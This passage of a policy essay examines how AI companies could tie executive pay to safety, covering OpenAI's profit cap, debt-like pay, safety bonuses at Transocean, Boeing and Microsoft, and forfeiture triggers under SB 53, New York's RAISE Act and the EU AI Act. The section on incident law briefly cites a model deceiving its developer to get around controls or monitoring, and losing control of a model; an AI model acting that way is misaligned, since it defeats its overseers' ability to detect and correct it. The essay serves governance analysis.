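These protections would not stop every abuse. If a head of safety sends alarming test results to a regulator, the company may call that a leak of confidential information, which a typical misconduct clause covers. The rule should protect such reports even when they contain company secrets. If the company tries to take money from someone who recently raised a concern, it should have to prove that it would have done the same to an executive who had kept quiet.

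A freeze on sales needs its own safeguards, because even a false accusation could make an executive miss a tender offer, and the next one may be a year away. If the investigation clears an executive, they should be able to sell at the price of the offer they missed. Forfeited money should go to somebody other than the company, so that management never profits from finding a critic at fault.

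## Profit caps and debt-like pay

Malus and escrow take money from an executive after a lapse. A company can also change how much the executive stands to gain from taking risks. A profit cap limits the total return that the holder of a stake may receive. Debt-like pay is a deferred sum with a fixed maximum value, which the executive loses if the company fails or incurs large penalties. OpenAI had a profit cap from 2019 to 2025, while the case for debt-like pay comes mostly from research on banks.

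### A careful plan and a hasty one

Suppose the executives of an AI company can choose between two plans. The careful plan pays them 40 for certain. The hasty plan skips most of the testing. It has a 10 percent chance of paying them 500 and otherwise pays nothing. The hasty plan pays 50 on average, so executives who care only about their average pay will choose it.

| Cap | Careful plan | Hasty plan, on average | Average excess above the cap, hasty plan |
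|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

A cap of 100 makes the careful plan four times as attractive as the hasty one. A cap of 1,000 changes nothing, because neither plan pays that much. The two plans are equally attractive at a cap of 400, so whoever sets the cap needs a rough idea of how large the payoff could be. That is very hard to estimate for a company developing a new technology.

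Profit above the cap also has to go to someone. With a cap of 100, that recipient gets 40 on average from the hasty plan and nothing from the careful one. The cap therefore moves the financial reason to gamble from the executives to the recipient, and it doesn't make anyone pay for the harm to outsiders if the hasty plan goes wrong.

### OpenAI's cap

OpenAI (2019) announced its "capped-profit" company in March 2019, when it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and the original nonprofit would own everything above it. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million stake would reach the cap only after $1 billion in returns.

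OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. It declined to disclose Microsoft's cap, according to Fortune (2019). The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Sam Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", and mentions a reported 20 percent annual increase in the cap, which would double it in about four years.

OpenAI staff received profit participation units instead of the usual RSUs and stock options, as Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity* explains. These were rights to a share of future profits, and investors bought them from staff in tender offers, according to Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. A holder close to a unit's profit cap has little to gain by waiting and a lot to lose if the company does badly, so it makes sense to sell at the next opportunity.

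If a gamble had succeeded, OpenAI's nonprofit would have received the returns above the cap, and its board also controlled the company. OpenAI tried to keep directors' personal financial interests out of the board's decisions by letting only a minority of directors hold stakes and barring those directors from votes where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Staff and investors also had to agree in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

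In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among court documents, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote of the cap that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud computing, which the cap did not cover. By early 2023, Microsoft's planning documents included a target return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times the investment, so even a cap below ten times the investment could allow a very large profit.

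Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI, conceded the same point. When a lawyer asked him about his earlier testimony that capped profits were compatible with OpenAI's nonprofit commitments, he answered, "It depends on how high the cap is" (Fortune, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026).

### Ordinary shares since October 2025

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind the cap. In May 2025 it was still planning to turn the profit-sharing units into ordinary stock, according to Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, in *What OpenAI’s Governance Reversal Means*. It completed the change on 28 October 2025, and everyone with a stake now holds the same kind of share, with no limit on its value. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the split on that date:

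| Holder | Share of the company | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit | 26% | About $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About $135 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | About $235 billion |

The foundation still appoints all the company's directors. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares only if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

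The change has made some executives extremely rich on paper. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk lost his case against OpenAI that month. He had wanted the court to make OpenAI a nonprofit again and remove Altman and Brockman as officers, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*.

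The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that OpenAI's nonprofit gave up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars by surrendering its right to profits above the caps. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), says in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit's new stake makes it one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. Both claims can be true, since a charity can be very rich and still have sold its rights for too little. Outsiders can't tell whether the price was fair because OpenAI never published most of the caps.

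For safety, the change in how the foundation's stake pays off matters more than the price. Its old claim paid nothing until investors had reached their caps, so it resembled a stock option. Most of its wealth is now in ordinary shares, which lose value in a moderate setback as well as a disaster. Its payoff is therefore less skewed toward extreme success, although the warrant still pays out only if growth is spectacular. By contrast, executives and staff, whose upside used to be limited, now have unlimited upside.

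### A cap that falls after a safety failure

OpenAI's cap was a weak safety tool even while it lasted. It limited investors' gains whether the company had been careful or reckless, and it took nothing away after a lapse. An investor whose stake had grown twentyfold under a 100-fold cap would have kept all of it even if the company had released a model without testing it.

A cap could be more useful if it fell when an independent panel found a serious breach of the safety framework. Suppose the executives in the example have a cap of 1,000, which is too high to affect their choice by itself but drops to 100 after such a finding. If the hasty plan breaks the framework and the panel has a one-in-two chance of discovering this before the award pays out, a successful hasty plan pays 500 half the time and 100 the other half, or 300 on average. Since the plan succeeds only one time in ten, it is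 worth 30, so the executives would do better with the careful plan, which is worth 40.

With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the hasty plan is still worth 42. The careful plan is worth more only if that chance exceeds one in four. Lowering the cap to zero would only make the two plans equal in value at a one-in-five chance.

The award agreement would have to state both caps in advance, so that the board could not choose a more lenient one after a failure. It could also include smaller cuts, such as from 1,000 to 400 after a near miss. The excess should go to someone outside the company who has no say in its decisions. An executive whose award is worth only 80 would lose nothing when the cap fell to 100, so the agreement would also need to cancel a percentage of small awards. Anyone who had already sold would have to return money, unless part of the proceeds was in escrow.

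OpenAI's experience suggests that such a cap would also need protection from those whose returns it limits. According to GeekWire, a large financing led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring by the end of 2025. Microsoft could block changes to the structure, but as an investor it had little reason to defend a limit on returns. A cap takes effect only when a company is very successful, which is also when investors would gain most from removing it.

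### Paying executives like lenders

Debt-like pay limits gains differently, by treating the executive like a lender. A lender gets back at most the agreed sum with interest, however well the borrower does, but can lose everything if the borrower fails. An executive paid this way gains nothing extra if the company does exceptionally well, and has a reason to prevent its collapse.

*Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann, 2010) explains why shares have the opposite effect at a bank. Its example is a bank with $100 of assets, financed by $90 of deposits, $4 of bonds and $6 of shares. A holding company owns all the bank's shares, which it financed with $2 of its own bonds and $4 of its own shares. The manager is paid in the holding company's shares.

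Suppose the manager can make a bet with equal chances of gaining $9 and losing $12. The bank would lose $1.50 on average. The holding company's shareholders would gain $2.50 on average, because they would either gain $9 or lose only their $4 stake. A manager whose pay follows their shares would also gain on average. Bondholders and depositors, or the government that insures the depositors, would bear the rest of the loss. Deferring the manager's shares for longer would not remove this incentive, because shareholders would still receive all of the gain and bear only part of the loss.

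Bebchuk and Spamann therefore propose paying bankers a percentage of the combined value of the shares and bonds. On the same bet, that value would rise by $9 or fall by $10, an average loss of 50 cents, so the manager would turn it down. The manager's pay would still not reflect the depositors' possible $2 loss. In testimony to Congress, Bebchuk (2009) suggested also linking pay to a measure of the expected cost of a government bailout, perhaps based on the market price of insurance against the bank's default.

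*Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) makes the more general case for paying executives partly in "inside debt", which is money their own company owes them, such as pensions and deferred cash. It argues that inside debt is better than a bonus for avoiding bankruptcy, because an executive loses that bonus whether creditors recover 80 cents on the dollar or 10. An executive who is also a creditor still has a reason to limit creditors' losses once bankruptcy is certain.

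Debt-like pay has precedents. Knowledge at Wharton cites research finding that 13 percent of chief executives held more debt than equity in their companies. After the US government rescued the insurer AIG, the company based 80 percent of a new bonus on the value of its junior debt and the rest on its shares. Sundaram and Yermack (2005) found that chief executives with a lot of debt-like pay ran their companies more conservatively.

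### Dudley's performance bond

William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted to use debt-like pay against misconduct as well as insolvency. The largest US banks had paid well over $100 billion in fines since 2008, and their shareholders had borne nearly all of it. In *Enhancing Financial Stability by Improving Culture in the Financial Services Industry* (2014), he proposed paying a sizeable part of any large fine out of the deferred debt owed to senior managers and material risk takers. He compared this to the deposit a tenant pays on a flat.

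Suppose 200 senior people at a bank each have $5 million of deferred debt, for a pool of $1 billion. A regulator fines the bank $600 million, and half of the fine comes out of the pool. Each person loses $1.5 million, and the shareholders pay the other $300 million. If this leaves the pool below its required minimum, the bank pays its senior people less in cash and defers more of their pay until the pool is refilled.

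Dudley suggested that the debt start vesting after five years and then vest evenly over the next five. If a failure surfaced in the middle of year six, all of the debt would still be unvested, whereas the current UK minimum could leave nothing for malus to reduce. People who left the bank would remain exposed, so they couldn't avoid losses by resigning when they noticed a problem.

Everyone in the pool pays, including people who did nothing wrong. Dudley saw this as an advantage because colleagues would watch one another and raise problems early. That is plausible before a breach, but afterwards the same 200 people would all save money if the regulator never found out. Dudley also wanted authorities to be more lenient with banks that promptly report themselves, and a pool for AI executives would need a similar discount to avoid rewarding silence.

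### What a version for AI companies would need

A bank's pool of deferred pay works because regulators regularly impose large fines. An AI near miss may lead to no fine, so the company would need a schedule of charges, such as 20 percent of the pool for releasing a model without a required test. An independent body would have to decide when a charge applied. Also, no bond's price reflects the harm an AI model might do to outsiders. The cost of liability insurance might come closest, but insurers would have little past data and would exclude or limit the largest risks.

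Deferred pay would have to stay debt-like. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* points out that executives can sometimes invest their deferred pay in shares or withdraw it before retirement, which may destroy the intended effect. The terms should therefore forbid both, along with hedging. Payment should also fall on a fixed date. Bebchuk warned that shares executives can sell only at retirement give successful executives a reason to leave, and tying deferred pay to departure would do the same.

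Bebchuk did not want governments to dictate the form of pay outside finance. He made an exception for banks because their failures impose costs on the government and the economy that shareholders do not bear. A catastrophic AI accident would also impose such costs, so his reasoning arguably extends to frontier developers. Unlike banks, though, these developers have no insured depositors, and the government has not promised to cover their losses. A company could adopt debt-like pay voluntarily whether or not governments should require it.

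The more serious objection is that debt-like pay has little effect at a company with little debt and a rising share price. In Edmans and Liu's own model, equity suits young, growing companies, and debt has its strongest effect when insolvency is near. Shareholders might support debt-like pay because lenders could charge a safer company less interest, but the saving is small if the company borrows little. Edmans considers it an advantage that executives' shares outgrow their debt in good times, because they then have less need to worry about creditors, but those may be the times when an AI company is releasing the most dangerous models.

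Suppose an executive has $10 million in shares and $10 million in debt-like pay, and a hasty release would raise the share price by 5 percent, a gain of $500,000. If there is a one-in-five chance that the haste is discovered and the executive loses all the debt-like pay, the expected loss is $2 million, so the executive has good reason to wait. If the shares then rise tenfold, the gain from another hasty release that raises the price by 5 percent is $5 million, while the expected loss is still $2 million.

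Deducting money from the pool for safety breaches means the penalty no longer depends on bankruptcy, but the pool must also grow with the executive's shareholding and, on these figures, equal at least a quarter of it. For a hired executive with $20 million in shares, a company could do this by deferring $5 million in pay. Brockman's pool would have to be about $7.5 billion, which he could realistically fund only by agreeing to exchange some of his shares.

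## Pay tied to safety records in other industries

Oil, mining, aircraft and software companies have linked executives' pay to safety or security. Most of their schemes adjust a bonus before it is paid, which is milder than malus or clawback, but they provide evidence of what boards choose to measure, how much money depends on it, and what executives lose after a disaster.

### Transocean's safety bonus for 2010

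The drilling contractor Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees. The company nevertheless told shareholders that 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". SEC staff demanded fuller support for that claim, according to an August 2011 letter from the company (Transocean, 2011).

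The statement was accurate by the company's own measures. Safety made up 25 percent of the annual bonus, split equally between an injury rate and a severity rate. The injury rate counted every work injury that needed more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. For the severity rate, managers scored each incident by how badly it could have ended, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. A later letter from Transocean (2011) gives the results. The table uses the 2008 severity rate as recalculated under the later method.

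| Year | Injury rate | Severity rate | Employee deaths | Safety payout, % of target | Whole bonus, % of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 | 0 | 87.4 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 | 67.4 | 44.8 |

Injuries fell every year while deaths rose. In 2010, the bonus formula would have paid 115 percent of target for safety without any adjustment. Steven Newman, Transocean's chief executive, suggested paying nothing for the injury rate, and the board's pay committee agreed. But the committee still paid about 134 percent of target for the severity measure.

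The committee's cut lowered the total bonus from about 57 percent of target to 45 percent. Newman's target was $900,000 for a full year, so the cut cost him about $107,000. In February 2011 the committee raised his salary by $200,000. After press coverage of the "best year" line, senior executives said they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

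Half of the bonus depended on cash flow and a quarter on safety, so the plan rewarded saving money more than it rewarded safety. A presidential commission blamed the explosion on decisions by Transocean, BP and Halliburton that saved time and money, according to the Press Herald. That doesn't prove that the bonus plan influenced anyone on the rig, and BP made many of the decisions.

### Why injury rates miss disasters

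Most workplace injuries come from falls, dropped objects and trapped hands, while blowouts and refinery explosions come from failures to control pressure, gas or heat. A company can get better at preventing common injuries while getting worse at preventing blowouts and explosions. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, BP and Transocean managers were aboard partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day of work.

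After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe.

The injury rate is also noisy. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means roughly 149 injuries, and the target of 0.73 would have meant about 147. Chance alone can easily move a total of that size by a dozen in either direction, so the committee was basing bonuses partly on luck. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell et al., 2021) studied 17 years of data on this type of rate, attributed 96 to 98 percent of its variation to chance, and found no discernible link between injury rates and deaths.

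Transocean's severity rate sensibly tried to fix the problem by giving weight to near misses. It failed because the company added together incidents from the whole fleet, which scored 7,133 points in 2010. If each of the nine employee deaths counted for 30 points, together they contributed 270, less than 4 percent of the total. One rig had a severity rate of 677.7, about 19 times the fleet average, but this had little effect on a total drawn from about 130 rigs.

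A drilling company could instead measure its defences against a blowout, for example by checking whether shut-off equipment passes its tests and how much critical maintenance is overdue. An AI company could similarly test its safeguards rather than count minor incidents.

### Whether safety bonuses hide injuries

A company can lower its recorded injury rate by preventing injuries or by not recording them. An executive's bonus may encourage underreporting if the executive passes the target down to site managers, who then pressure workers not to report injuries. Transocean's plan covered staff with bonus targets as low as 10 percent of salary, so some of the people who recorded incidents may have reduced their own bonuses by doing so.

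Under-reporting of injuries is common. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors on a large construction site with medical claims from the same workers. Contractors whose employees rated the company's attitude to safety as poor had left 81 percent of reportable injuries out of their logs, compared with 47 percent where employees rated it as good. The study did not rely on workers' memories, so it is strong evidence of how many injuries go unreported, but it did not examine bonuses.

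For *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices, 58 percent of whom said their site rewarded workers for avoiding injuries or penalized them for getting hurt. Reporting was about half as common where workers faced discipline for getting hurt, but rewards had little association with reporting. The survey recorded apprentices' impressions at one point in time, so it can't show that discipline caused the lower reporting.

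The GAO, which audits for Congress, reviewed the research in 2012 and found only six studies of safety incentive programmes. Two examined injury reporting, and neither found an effect. Experts the GAO interviewed still thought rewards for low injury rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries.

The evidence that punishing people for injuries suppresses injury reports is therefore better than the evidence that bonuses do. None of these studies tested executives' bonuses. Those might have a weaker effect because executives don't fill in the injury log, or a stronger one because executives control the managers who do. Boeing's current plan could be a useful test. Its annual score includes the employee injury rate and sets bonuses for more than 100,000 people. Each employee gains almost nothing by hiding one injury, but a plant manager with a target to meet could gain more.

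### How little of the pay was at stake

Whether a scheme could cost executives a substantial amount of pay depended mostly on how much weight it gave to safety, and Boeing has tried both kinds. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 Boeing added an operational part, which included safety and quality, to its annual bonus. By 2023 that part carried 25 percent of the bonus's weight. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight.

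Boeing responded by raising the weight of operational goals to 60 percent in its commercial aircraft division and limiting those goals to safety and quality (Dunshee, 2024, *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes*). The weight stayed at 25 percent in the other two divisions. Executives who worked across the company received the average of the three divisions' scores, so safety and quality counted for about 37 percent of their score. One of the goals was to deliver 737 MAX aircraft built before 2023, which would also have brought in cash.

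The heavier weight lasted one year. For 2025 Boeing adopted a single company-wide score, based 80 percent on financial results and 20 percent on "safety and execution", which includes progress on late programmes. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) breaks down the final score of 131 percent into 76 points for cash flow, 40 for revenue, and 15 for safety and execution. If Boeing had scored zero on safety and execution, its executives would still have received 116 percent of their target bonuses.

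Microsoft gave security even less weight. After Satya Nadella took his reduced bonus in 2024, the company made security a separate category worth 10 percent of his cash bonus for the year to June 2025, according to its *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025). The board scored that category at 140 percent, which earned him about $1.05 million. His whole cash bonus was $9.6 million, almost double his 2024 bonus, according to figures compiled by Fintool.

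The next table compares the amount tied to safety or security with each chief executive's total target pay, meaning salary, target bonus and target share awards.

| Chief executive's pay plan | Total target pay | Target amount tied to safety or security | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transocean, 2010 | $7.2 million | $225,000 | 3.1% |
| Boeing, 2025 | $22 million | $600,000, including execution goals | 2.7% |
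| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $60 million | $750,000 | 1.3% |

The 10 and 25 percent weights apply only to the cash bonus, which is a small part of total pay. None of these chief executives had a safety or security measure in that year's share awards. Nadella's $50 million target stock award depended on revenue growth, and growth in Xbox content and services counted for 15 percent of it, or $7.5 million. Ten times as much of his pay therefore depended on video games as on security. His total pay fell to $90.6 million the following year, and Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes the drop to weaker Xbox revenue.

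### Who keeps the score

Microsoft's independent directors gave Nadella a security score of 140, but they relied largely on what the company told them about its own work. Their reasons mostly describe effort, such as a security programme that used the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, a new programme for European governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. The directors also cited "quantifiable progress" in areas such as detecting threats, but their published explanation gives no figures for intrusions prevented or weaknesses left open, so shareholders could not check whether the score was fair.

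Transocean's severity scores had a similar weakness, because the managers responsible for a rig scored the incidents on it, subject to the company's own review.

Boeing's recent measures are more independent. The company developed six indicators with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, including hours spent redoing faulty work and the number of unfinished jobs on aircraft leaving the factory. Boeing also uses them to judge whether a production line is ready to speed up, and the FAA agreed to a higher limit on 737 MAX production in late 2025 after Boeing stayed within the agreed ranges. A manager who falsified these figures would be misleading a regulator that can limit production, which is much riskier than misleading a pay committee.

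Boeing's own directors still decided the bonus itself. According to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the pay committee gave no fixed weight to any single safety or execution goal and chose the final score through a "holistic review". Directors could therefore let a good result elsewhere offset a poor one on a measure the FAA had helped design.

### Cutting pay to zero

Transocean's board paid its top executives no bonuses for 2009 after four deaths in different parts of the world, even though the company reported a "best-ever" injury rate for the year. Its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded less than four months after that year ended. One case can't show that the penalty had no effect, but it did not fix whatever was wrong on the rig. The board was more lenient for 2010, although more people had died.

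Boeing's commercial and defence divisions also both scored zero in 2024. Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) puts the average bonus for its top executives at 14 percent of target, excluding the chief executive who joined that August. His predecessor, David Calhoun, received no bonus and had already declined one of $2.8 million for 2023, Fortune (2024) reported. It is unclear how much the safety measures contributed to these results, because Boeing did not publish separate safety and financial scores. If each division's score was a simple weighted average, a zero means that the safety and financial parts both scored zero, and the executives would have received nothing under any weighting.

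Two other penalties at Boeing were weaker than they looked. The board cut executives' 2024 share awards by about 22 percent to match the fall in the share price after the accident, so executives received as many shares as the full award would have given them before it. The board also made part of the awards depend on two safety goals, which were to run a survey on safety culture and to set limits on when work could move along the production line. Executives would lose 25 percent of that part if Boeing finished the goals in 2025, and all of it if Boeing finished later. Management controlled both goals, so the harshest penalty in the plan applied to tasks that executives could easily complete.

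Rio Tinto's board cut executive pay without any preset measure. In May 2020 the mining company blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, a site sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, to reach iron ore worth an estimated A$135 million. The blast was legal, but the company's own review found that it fell short of Rio's internal standards, RNZ (2020) reported. Rio Tinto cancelled the 2020 bonuses of three executives and took £1 million off a 2016 share award that its chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, was due to receive in 2021. The cut to the share award was malus, and it followed a breach of the company's own rules rather than of the law. A company that broke its AI safety framework could likewise have breached its own rules without breaking the law.

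Jacques lost more than £2.7 million in all, according to Mining Weekly's *Rio execs suffer for Juukan mistake*. That did not satisfy investors, and within weeks Rio announced that all three executives would leave. Jacques's total pay for 2020 still rose to about £7.2 million, because his remaining older share awards had gained so much value. About 60 percent of shareholder votes went against the company's pay report in 2021.

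Boeing's clawback policy goes further than any of these bonus schemes. The board may recover incentive pay from an executive who broke a law or company policy in a way that compromised product safety, or who negligently supervised someone who did. The violation must have had, or been reasonably likely to have, a serious effect on the company, its customers or the public. The policy therefore covers near misses, and it does not require a financial restatement. But the board decides whether to recover the pay and whether to disclose any recovery.

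A new employer can undo a clawback by reimbursing the executive. When Boeing hired Jesus Malave as chief financial officer in 2025, it paid him $7 million in cash to offset shares that his previous employer had clawed back. That clawback may not have followed any failure, since companies sometimes reclaim recent awards simply because an executive resigns. But a similar payment would also cancel a safety penalty.

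## Which AI safety events could trigger forfeiture

Boeing's clawback policy can apply to a near miss, but only if directors decide that someone compromised product safety. A board writing a similar clause for AI executives would have to be more exact about which events count, because AI has few settled safety rules. A good trigger passes five tests:

1. People outside the company can observe it. Courts may refuse to enforce forfeiture over something that only the company can see.
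2. Executives cannot easily manipulate it, for instance by changing how the company measures something.
3. It follows from a decision that identifiable people made or should have made.
4. It comes to light while someone other than the executive still holds the pay. Under a deferral like the UK banks' minimum, that means within about four years.
5. It does not punish honest reporting. If executives lose money whenever a problem becomes known, they have a reason to keep problems quiet.

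### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, obliges frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
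- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

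The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly. It covers deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed its safety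 chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing or reasonably believing that it happened | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
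| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California and New York define reportable incidents very narrowly. A foreign government could copy a frontier developer's best model without causing a reportable incident in either state, as long as nobody was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that includes property damage or loss, so the law may protect an employee who reports a theft that the company has no duty to report. The EU code treats stolen weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

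The 15-day and 72-hour state deadlines start only when the developer discovers an incident, so they may never start for a developer that doesn't check its logs.

### Grading the candidates

The table grades eight possible triggers against the five tests.

| Trigger | Visible to outsiders | Hard to manipulate | Traceable to decisions | Appears in time | Safe for honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
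| Regulator's finding of a breach | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Legally reportable incident | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Breach of the company's safety framework | Fair | Poor, unless changes take effect slowly | Good | Good | Fair |
| Late or missing incident report | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
| Materially wrong safety report | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair, with a discount for self-correction |
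| Theft of model weights | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Harm above a set threshold | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Benchmark scores | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor |

A regulator's finding is the most credible trigger, but an investigation and lawsuit can last longer than a four-year holdback. A company might also settle without admitting anything, and the state penalties are too small to discourage settling. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.1 trillion, so a $1 million fine would be less than a millionth of its value. A forfeiture clause should therefore include a regulator's finding as a trigger, but it can't depend on one alone.

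If reportable incidents or stolen weights trigger forfeiture, an executive who promptly reports one loses money they might have kept by saying nothing. Outsiders might not find out, because California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Both states will publish only anonymised annual totals, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. A capable foreign intelligence service can also steal weights despite good security.

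Penalising late reports solves much of this problem, because an executive can avoid the penalty by reporting on time. An incident could lead to forfeiture only if the company hid it, reported it late or had broken its own rules beforehand.

Harm above a set threshold could trigger forfeiture. California's threshold, for example, is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Such harm is hard to dispute, but forfeiture would come too late to prevent it. The harm may also be hard to trace to one executive's decision, for example if a terrorist group used several companies' models over two years to make a weapon.

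### A corrected risk report as the equivalent of a restatement

The SEC's clawback rule depends on published accounts that a company must correct if they were wrong. AI companies have started to publish similar accounts of their safety risks. Under SB 53, a large developer (one with over $500 million in annual revenue) must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a new frontier model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether it follows its safety framework. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports and released its second, *Risk Report* (2026), in August.

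A required correction of such a document could trigger forfeiture. Like the SEC rule, the forfeiture rule should also apply once the board reasonably should have seen the need for a correction, so that a company could not avoid forfeiture by never issuing one.

The rule would have to separate errors from new information, as accounting rules do. Anthropic's August report contains a likely example of each, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". If newer, more capable models explain that change, the earlier rating was right when Anthropic published it. The company also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. That revision corrected an error, because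 the gap already existed when Anthropic made the earlier assessment.

Small reporting errors shouldn't trigger forfeiture. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic's February report had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey on whether its model could automate research. METR (2026) also judged the survey weak evidence and the report's case inadequate, but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that emerged later. A correction should count as material only if it changes a risk rating, a finding on whether a model has reached a danger threshold, a required safeguard or a decision to release the model.

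### How fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

A harder case concerns the August report's section on AI doing AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of that work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what the company told the public with what it wrote in the private version that METR read:

| Public version | Private version |
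|---|---|
| AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low |
| | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current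 models.

Under a correction rule, the August report should have led to a published correction, because readers did not learn that Anthropic thought it might be over the threshold. The case for taking anyone's pay is much weaker. The company's central estimate was below two, so the public statement was defensible as written, and SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A panel would need evidence that someone removed the doubt from the public version to make the company look safer.

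Outsiders could not settle that question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. That period covers a four-year holdback, so a panel with access could compare the two versions.

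### Making corrections affordable

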